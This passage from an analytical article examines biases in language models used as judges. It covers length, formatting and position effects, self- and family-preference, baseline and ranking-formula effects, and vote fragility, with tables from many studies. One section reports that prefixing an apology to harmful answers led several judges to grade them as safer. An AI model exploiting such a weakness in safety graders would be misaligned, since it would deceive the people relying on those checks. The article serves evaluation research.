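The new parser moved Llama 3.3 70B from fourth place to first when the prompt had no examples, and from last to fourth when it had five. Dwivedi and Soni combine these two settings when they write that the old parser made their strongest model look like the weakest. The model came first only without examples and last only with five. Its first place is also uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps with Gemini's.

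The cause of the failures is less clear than their effect. Dwivedi and Soni say the original parser missed labels inside longer sentences, and they give an example that ends with the label "World". But the code they print searches the whole text for each label, so it would have found "World" there. They also capped each output at 20 tokens, and their example sentence would have reached that limit before the label. Cut-off answers may therefore have caused some of the failures, but they can't explain the ones the new parser recovered from the same outputs.

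## When does answer style or model family pick the winner?

A judge that likes bullet points does little harm to a ranking when every candidate writes them. The trouble starts when one candidate uses them more than another. The earlier equation for the pull of first place needs only a small change to show this. Let *f_X* and *f_Y* be the amount of some surface feature, such as length or formatting, in the two answers, and let *w* be the weight the judge gives it. With *d* as X's true advantage,

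chance that X wins = logistic(*d* + *w*(*f_X* − *f_Y*))

If both answers have the same amount of the feature, the bracket is zero and *w* has no effect. Otherwise the judge's bias affects the two answers unequally. Suppose Y is truly better (*d* = −0.4) and the bias, whether towards the answer shown first or towards formatting, has a strength of 0.81.

| What the judge favours | X wins when shown first | X wins when shown second | Average of both orders |
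|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 60% | 23% | 42% |
| Formatting, which only X uses | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Formatting, which both use | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders corrects for position but not for formatting, because X's answer keeps its formatting in either position. X would lose its lead only if Y formatted about half of its answers too.

### Two measurements of length bias

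Developers have worried for years that judges favor longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which estimates how a candidate would do if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether length is still a problem. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, while Soumik (2026) found that some judges strongly preferred longer answers. Soumik's paper shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the one by Shi, Ma and colleagues.

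The choice of judges can't explain the conflict, since all five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21.

| Judge | Norman: correlation of length with verdict | Soumik: net preference for the longer answer | Soumik: net preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
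| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues used unedited MT-Bench answers. For each pair, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's verdict. The highest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The net preference is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share on which it picked the shorter one, so +0.44 means the judge picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one.

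Both results can be right because a preference for length, like a preference for answer order, matters mainly when the answers are close in quality. A judge that never calls a tie and has a net preference of +0.44 for longer answers picks the longer of two equally good answers 72% of the time, which corresponds to a pull of 0.94 in the equation. If one answer in each pair is much better (*d* = 4 or −4) and the better answer is the longer one half the time, the same judge picks the longer answer in only 51.9% of comparisons, and the correlation between being longer and winning is about 0.04. Ordinary answers also tend to differ in length by less than a factor of 2.8, which would weaken the pull further.

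This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many MT-Bench comparisons are closer than that, and longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge could show a positive correlation. Soumik tested this with 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. By contrast, Norman and colleagues' correlations are all smaller than the sampling error for 2,391 comparisons, which is about 0.02. Perhaps the longer answers on MT-Bench are no better on average, or a preference for length cancels out some opposite effect. The correlations would also move towards zero if lengths were matched to the wrong answers after the swap, though nothing in the paper suggests this happened. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the single judge prompt they used and their way of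 measuring length bias.

Soumik's numbers are also uncertain. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a net preference is up to 0.14, so the preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are clear, but Claude's apparent preference for short answers, a margin of six verdicts, could be chance. One passage says that all the judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts the paper's own figures. It may be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork, which supports the view that the bias varies by judge.

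A team comparing candidates of very different quality can probably ignore length. If two candidates are close in quality and one usually writes longer answers, Soumik's figures are the better guide to the risk.

### Formatting

Soumik's judges had stronger preferences about formatting than about length. Soumik showed them 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so answer order can't explain the result. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this preference in some judges but didn't remove it. If Gemini Pro never called a tie, its score of +0.76 means it picked the markdown version 88% of the time.

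Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so the preference for markdown might be legitimate. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs and picked markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and the other four judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%, which is clearly below the judge at 97% but not clearly below the one at 73%.

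GPT-4o looks neutral on length and formatting in these tests but may not be elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed 39.4% of its verdicts after they recast answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% after they changed answer length. As in Yorke's reruns, some of these changes may be noise or cancel out, so the figures don't show how far a ranking would move.

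### Apologies in safety grading

Models usually apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so a judge that associates apologies with safety can mistake an apologetic answer for a safe one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges by adding an apology to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the answer opens with an apology and a statement that a chatbot can't respond, then provides the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

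The researchers ran two tests and averaged the results over both answer orders. In the first, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the second, the judge compared answers from two models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

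| Judge | Apology: net wins against an identical answer | Apology: shift in win rate between models | Longer wording: net wins against the same content | Longer wording: shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points | −25% | −1 point |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points | −14% | −1 point |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 points | −12% | −1 point |
| Mistral Large | +39% | +1 point | −5% | −1 point |
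| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point | 0% | 0 points |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points | +8% | −1 point |

The table also supports the explanation for the conflict over length. In one study, the same judges had much larger preferences when the answers were otherwise equal than when they came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the shorter of two equivalent answers by a net 25%, but rewording all of a model's answers to make them longer changed that model's win rate by only one point.

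The apology still had a large effect on comparisons between models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a model that should win 43% of comparisons would win about 58% if all its answers opened with an apology and none of its opponent's did. It would look like the safer model even though the apology removed none of the harmful text from its answers. Command R, as the judge, would instead penalise the apology.

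Adding a fake source to an answer tended to hurt it. For Command R, the net loss was 48% against an otherwise identical answer, and 8 points of win rate in comparisons between models. Larger judges were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't necessarily more robust, because apologies and safe answers usually appear together in the labelled data. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

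### What happens inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the cause of such preferences in the judge's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. They changed only surface features of answers, for example by adding filler phrases, a claim that most reviewers liked the answer, or a label attributing it to GPT-4 or GPT-2. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers examined the hidden states of three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B).

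For each kind of change, they compared the hidden states for the original and altered answers. The differences pointed in a consistent direction, which they summarised as a vector *v*. They then changed the hidden state *h* at one layer while the judge was reading:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α made the judge score an unaltered answer as if it had the surface feature, and a negative α returned an altered answer roughly to its original score. Random vectors of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The directions also helped predict which altered answers would lose points. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, a predictor using these directions identified the one that lost points 82% of the time on three held-out benchmarks, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text.

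These results help explain why style biases repeat so well. The judge responds to the feature consistently each time it reads the answer. But the researchers fitted the directions only to cases where altering the feature had clearly changed the score, so the results don't show how common such cases are. Changing *v* is enough to change the score, but the model may normally produce the bias through another mechanism as well.

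### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A model's habits of style and reasoning appear in everything it writes. If it scores those habits highly when judging, it will favour its own answers, and this preference follows the candidate as a preference for length or formatting does. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models preferred their own news summaries and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own text.

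Newer models still seem to favour their own answers. Arena (2026), which runs a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This figure is relative, so if voters picked a model's answer 40% of the time, the model itself would pick it 68% of the time. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes the analysis, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Most favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family.

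A judge may score its own answers highly because they are good, and comparing its scores with human ratings partly accounts for this. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high.

### A matched control

Human ratings leave another explanation open. A model that answers a question wrongly often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. When it judges its own wrong answer against a correct one, it may be guessing, and a judge that guesses will pick its own answer half the time without any preference for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

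1. Find the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Measure how much support the judge gives its own answer, as the probability that it votes for that answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and measure the judge's support for it.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

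The difference is the extra support a judge gives an inferior answer because it wrote the answer itself. The researchers applied the control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reruns of four earlier studies. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Support for its own inferior answer | Support for others' inferior answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |
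| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |

On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The rerun of the 2024 summarisation test reversed its result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than inferior summaries from other models. Summaries were classed as inferior based on GPT-5's ratings.

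The judges differed widely around the 10.4% average. That figure matches a plain average of the relative reductions in the 50 experiments other than summarisation, so judges that disfavoured their own answers offset judges that favoured them. Self-preference remained statistically significant in about half of all the experiments. It was most consistent in the Qwen models, and larger models tended to show more of it. Earlier studies were therefore right that self-preference exists, but without this control they greatly overstated its usual size and often misranked the judges by bias.

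The control has two weaknesses. First, two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether this mattered by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy, and got similar results. Second, their matching rule doesn't require the substitute to come from a different model family. If a judge also favours other models in its own family, subtracting its support for an answer from one of them would hide part of the bias.

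A judge can also give its own model a false win without favoring its own answers. Suppose models J and K each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and J grades both. J passes every correct answer. It rejects every wrong answer to a question it can solve, but passes half the wrong answers to questions it can't solve, whichever model wrote them. All 40 of J's mistakes are on questions it can't solve, so it passes 20 of them and scores itself 80. If half of K's 40 mistakes are on questions J can solve, J rejects those 20 and passes 10 of the other 20, so K scores 70. J wins by ten points although the models are equally accurate, and the matched control would show no self-preference.

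The forum discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* includes a similar argument, that two copies of a model tend to give the same answers, so one is likely to accept what the other wrote. Whether the cause is self-preference or shared mistakes, a team that only wants a fair ranking shouldn't have a model judge its own answers.

### Does a judge favour its relatives?

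Using a different model from the same family may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from another model in its family.

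Awuni and colleagues tested for family preference by asking whether a model family had a higher win rate under its own judge than under the other three judges. This comparison holds the candidate's quality fixed. Checking whether a judge favors its own family over the others would confuse preference with quality, because even a fair judge from the strongest family would favor its own family most.

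| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift from its own judge | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's average for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

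Qwen and Yi got the same lift from their own judges, although the last column alone makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. Yi's judge picked Yi in slightly less than half of its comparisons, but the other judges picked Yi even less often.

Judges favored their own family's model by an average of 6.7 points, enough to reverse a close ranking. For example, judges from other families put Llama five points ahead of Gemma, but Gemma's own judge raised Gemma by more than eight. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a panel of all four families in 18.5% of individual comparisons. These differences come partly from bias, so they may not cancel out in a ranking.

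The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted those comparisons as ties. Doing so removes the position bias, but it also hides any family preference in those comparisons. When the choice stayed the same after the swap, the lift was 21.1 points, but those comparisons came disproportionately from the steadier judges, so the figure isn't a corrected estimate.

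Familiarity may partly explain why judges favor text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and on average the judges assigned each token of a relative's text about twice the probability of a token of another family's text. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Some other quality could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, so this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Adding human labels to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged, but the two human labellers often disagreed, so their labels could have missed small differences in quality.

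*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a larger effect on medical questions. Eight judges each ranked eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. The gap was 1.22 positions for a judge's own answer alone. If judges had favored only their own answers, including the other answer from their family would have roughly halved the gap, so they probably favored that answer too. The paper cautions that it can't cleanly separate a judge's preference for its own answer from a preference for its family's answers.

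Other tests show less family preference, or a preference for another family. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories by their own model family only slightly. Han and Kim had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Arena votes. Relative to the human voters, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured Anthropic's. GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems and strongly favoured Anthropic's. Avoiding judges from the candidates' own families would not prevent a bias like Luna's.

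## Can the choice of opponent or the ranking formula pick the winner?

Many leaderboards, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rank candidates by their win rates against one fixed model, the *baseline*, to avoid comparing every pair. The method assumes that if X does better than Y against the baseline, X would also beat Y directly.

That assumption fails if the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y on 60% of prompts, Y beats Z on 60%, and Z beats X on 60%. Counting the baseline's own win rate as 50%, the rankings are:

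| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z 60%, Y 40% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | X 60%, Z 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | Y 60%, X 40% | Y, Z, X |

Each baseline gives a different winner and ranks the other two systems in the opposite order from their direct comparison. With Z as the baseline, for example, Y ranks above X even though X beats Y. A team that always used Z would get Y as the winner on every rerun.

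A judge with no noise can still produce a cycle. Suppose it always picks the answer that is better on at least two of three qualities. X ranks first on accuracy, second on clarity and third on completeness. Y ranks second on accuracy, third on clarity and first on completeness. Z ranks third on accuracy, first on clarity and second on completeness. X then beats Y on accuracy and clarity, Y beats Z on accuracy and completeness, and Z beats X on clarity and completeness. No answer is best by this judge's standard, so the choice of baseline determines any winner.

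### How often cycles occur

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature zero. For each pair of answers, they ran the judge twice in each order and averaged the four results into a preference between 0 and 1.

Besides full loops, they counted it as a violation when X beats Y and Y beats Z but X only ties with Z, as *TrustJudge* (2025) also does. They treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. By this count, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on the models compared. The rate was highest when all three were close in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%.

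Most of these cases were near-ties. Without the tie rule, full loops occurred on 0.25% to 2.9% of prompts for GPT-4-Turbo and on no more than 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Position bias explains many of the near-ties, because a judge that picks the first answer in both orders has an average preference of exactly 0.5. In the closest group of three models, all three of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same on 217 prompts when the answers were swapped. Only one of those prompts had a violation, compared with 67 violations on the other 588 prompts.

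A change that reduces position bias can increase cycles. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict, the number of prompts with three stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number of transitivity violations also rose, from 68 to 153.

Newer judges also produce few cycles once unstable verdicts are removed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* examined 800 groups of three summaries under eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Among groups whose three verdicts all stayed the same when the answer order was swapped, at most 1.7% formed a cycle, and four of the eight combinations had none. But in the worst combinations, the swap changed at least one verdict in all but 117 to 161 of the 800 groups.

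### How far the baseline moves a ranking

Cycles on single prompts mostly disappear in overall win rates. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models when they averaged both answer orders. A cycle appeared when they used only one judge call per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen, each with a win rate between 50% and 52%.

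The choice of baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% in direct comparison. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, but against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4-Turbo won 67% and GPT-4o won 68%. That one-point lead could easily be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept the same place from one ranking to another.

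First place hardly depended on the baseline, however. Yi-Large had the highest published win rate against every baseline except the weakest, Vicuna-13B, where it tied with GPT-4-Turbo after rounding. But it probably didn't deserve first place. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, adjusted for answer style, ranked it sixth of the 20 models. Correcting the judge's verdicts for answer length moved it from first to fourth.

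The researchers also tried a *round robin*, in which every candidate meets every other, and compared the result with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Their Kendall's tau values imply the following numbers of pairs, out of 190, in a different order from the human ranking:

| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| No length correction | 35 | 30 |
| Length correction | 17 | 13 |

The round robin fixed four or five pairs, while the length correction fixed 17 or 18. Comparing every pair keeps the ranking from depending on a single opponent, but a judge that favors long answers will favor them against any opponent.

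Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of the baseline in a larger study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with five open-weight judges and about 866,000 comparisons. For each judge, they compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from that judge's round robin and with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

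Kendall's tau with the round-robin ranking differed by 0.13 to 0.19 between the best and worst baseline opponents, depending on the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst baseline misordered 16 more of the 231 pairs than the best. Tau with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, so the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

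With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every candidate loses can't help rank them. On average, two candidates received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts against o3, compared with 61% against o3-mini, a mid-ranked baseline. By a standard calculation, detecting that one candidate beats another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ takes 617 such prompts. If verdicts differ on only 45% of prompts, the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as it has.

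Some of this error is ordinary noise, which more prompts would reduce. Once there were about 600 prompts, the average ranking from a fixed baseline matched the human ranking almost as well as the round robin did. Rankings that used o3 as the baseline still matched it much less well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline of middling strength, which has to change as the candidates improve. Their round robins also agreed only modestly with human voters (tau of 0.33 to 0.51).

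### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn a round robin into a single ranking, most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each candidate *i* a strength θ_i and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = logistic(θ_i − θ_j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely. Leaderboards often rescale these strengths to look like Elo ratings from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

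The formula uses one number to describe each candidate against every opponent, so it can't represent a cycle. If the three pairs in the example above each have the same number of comparisons, the formula gives X, Y and Z equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair, although every result was 60 to 40. In its basic form, the formula also doesn't account for ties or the effect of answer order.

An uneven schedule of comparisons can produce a winner. If the team compares X with Y more often than the other pairs, X's wins over Y outweigh its losses to Z, and the ranking is X, Z, Y. If Y and Z meet most often, Y comes first. The judge's preferences are the same in both cases. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a leaderboard's order depends on the method of combining verdicts as well as on the judge.

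### A tidy ranking from untidy verdicts

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that such formulas can make poor verdicts look orderly. They had four judges compare candidates with a baseline on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard Auto. Each judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five ratings predicted the overall verdict:

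overall verdict = *b_0* + *b_1* × correctness + … + *b_5* × style + unexplained part

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the ratings, which improved the predictions only slightly.

| Judge | Share of variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.9% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.8% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues put the average at about 55%, but the eight results they plot for the judges average 61.5%. Including a ninth result, the 0% they found after converting verdicts to ratings, lowers the average to 54.7%, which may be the source of the published figure.

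After the conversion to Elo-style ratings, the linear formula explained 99.8% of the variance, and the version with squares and products explained all of it. The researchers conclude that the conversion hides uncertainty by forcing the verdicts into a consistent order.

Averaging alone could have much the same effect. Suppose the unexplained part makes up 55% of the variance in single verdicts and real differences between candidates make up 10%. If the unexplained part is independent across prompts, averaging over 500 of them reduces it to 0.55 / 500, or about 0.001, while the differences between candidates stay at 0.10. The unexplained share falls from 55% to about 1% without any Elo formula. If the unexplained part is a bias towards one candidate, the ranking will look just as neat, but averaging won't have removed the bias.

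The near-perfect fit is also weak evidence because the study's sets contained only 10 to 12 models. If the analysis of ratings used one rating per model, the version with squares and products had 21 coefficients, enough to fit any set of ratings exactly. Two of the three sets also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Almost any criterion would rank models that far apart in the same order, which may be one reason most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

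Unexplained variance isn't necessarily error either. The judges were instructed to decide how much each criterion should count for the particular task, but the researchers' formula uses the same weights for every task. A judge might rightly go by correctness alone on coding prompts and by style alone on writing prompts. If the two ratings are unrelated and equally variable, and half the prompts are of each kind, the best fixed weights are 0.5 each, which leave 50% of the variance unexplained even though the judge followed its instructions perfectly.

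This probably doesn't account for DeepSeek's 90%, since GPT-4o-mini had the same instructions and left only 26% unexplained. Parsing may have contributed, because the software failed to extract 8% to 17% of DeepSeek's ratings in the relevant runs and recorded "no preference" instead. The analysis also counts ordinary noise as unexplained, so it can't distinguish noise from a judge ignoring its own criteria. The study's second measure, an index of validity, relies partly on Cronbach's alpha, the general form of the KR-20 coefficient, so it shares the weakness Zhu identified.

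### The other entrants

A model's rank can depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose X beats Y 52% of the time, and a third model, Z, is beaten by X 60% of the time and by Y 80% of the time.

| Candidate | Win rate without Z | Average win rate with Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 52% | 56% |
| Y | 48% | 64% |
| Z | – | 30% |

Adding Z puts Y in first place, even though X beats both Y and Z. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates in order of average win rate, so it also puts Y first. Whether Y is a false winner depends on what the ranking is for. Y is better at beating this pool, but a user choosing between X and Y would be slightly better off with X.

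In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this property on more than 100,000 human votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checked whether the remaining models kept their order. Including or excluding a family moved other models by up to four places.

Removing a family also removes its votes, which could change the ranking by chance. To check this, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random, and found that chance explained some of the movement but not all of it. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has over five million votes, so chance should matter less there. But the ranking will still depend on the pool, because more votes only make the estimates of the same win rates more precise. The votes in this study came from people, but a leaderboard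 that applies the formula to a judge's verdicts also depends on the pool.

### A handful of votes

When two candidates are nearly tied, a few comparisons can decide first place. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the winner, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model without those votes to confirm the change.

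| Data | Source of the preferences | Total | Removals that changed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human voters | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) |
| MT-Bench | Human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

These are worst cases because the method looks for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random from the 57,477 would almost never change the winner. The result shows how close the top two models were. Both were versions of GPT-4, and the two decisive votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

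Such upsets carry extra weight in the Bradley–Terry model. Each result pushes a candidate's estimated strength up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's prediction. A loss has a weight of 0.5 against an equal opponent, whom the candidate should beat 50% of the time, and 0.95 against one it should beat 95% of the time. One odd vote for a weak opponent therefore counts almost twice as much as a loss to a close rival.

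Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference in fragility between human votes and judge verdicts. They suggest that MT-Bench was less fragile because it has carefully designed questions and expert labellers. It also has only six models. Even there, removing 92 of the experts' votes would put claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4. The same two models changed places when Liu and colleagues adjusted judges' verdicts for answer order.

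## Does agreement with other judges or with human labels settle the matter?

If a few verdicts can decide first place, a judge that errs often might seem useless for ranking. There is a good argument that it isn't, because wrong verdicts can cancel. Suppose X deserves to win a share *p* of its comparisons with Y, and the judge reverses each verdict with probability *f*, whichever answer was better. X's measured win rate is then

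*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = 50% + (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − 50%)

As long as *f* is below one half, the errors shrink the better candidate's lead but don't reverse it. If X deserves 46% of the wins and the judge reverses 30% of verdicts, X gets 48.4% and Y still wins. The team needs about six times as many prompts to detect the smaller lead.

The argument fails if the errors favor one side. Suppose a more careful judge's only mistake is to give X a tenth of the comparisons that Y should win. This raises X's win rate from 46% to 51.4%, so the judge names the wrong winner even though 94.6% of its verdicts are right, compared with 70% for the careless judge.

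*JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 judge setups against a human-based leaderboard. According to Han and Kim, it showed that a judge's single verdicts can differ in quality from its ranking.

### Close pairs and far pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why some errors distort a ranking more than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, if one text is stronger than another by Δ, the odds that it wins are *e*^Δ to 1. At a gap of 0.1, the odds are about 1.1 to 1, so an inconsistent judge errs almost equally in both directions and the errors cancel. At a gap of 3, the odds are about 20 to 1, so almost every error favors the weaker text. These errors add up and push the scores closer together.

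In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave every judge the same 60% agreement with human verdicts and varied only where the errors fell. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on far pairs.

Six small models then judged 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its choice only 22% of the time when the two texts swapped positions, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its choice 78% of the time. The two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, a judge's consistency on pairs of texts that were far apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25.

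These results make a good case for using an inconsistent judge to sort 200 essays of very different quality. The case is weaker for choosing between the top two models on a leaderboard, which are usually close in quality. Brocai and Becker point out that a judge that gets the clear cases right and settles the close ones by length is much better than one that does the reverse. That is true for the essays, but if two models are nearly equal and one writes longer answers, such a judge will favor that model whether or not it is better. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and leaderboards compare similar models.

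### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim tested the hopeful argument on the 4,000 Arena comparisons described earlier, which cover nine systems. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis before requesting the verdicts. They predicted that the judges would agree poorly with voters on single comparisons (a median kappa below 0.6) but well on the ranking (a median Kendall's tau above 0.8). Only the first prediction was correct.

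| Judge | Same verdict in all three runs | Kappa with voters | Tau with the human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | – | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

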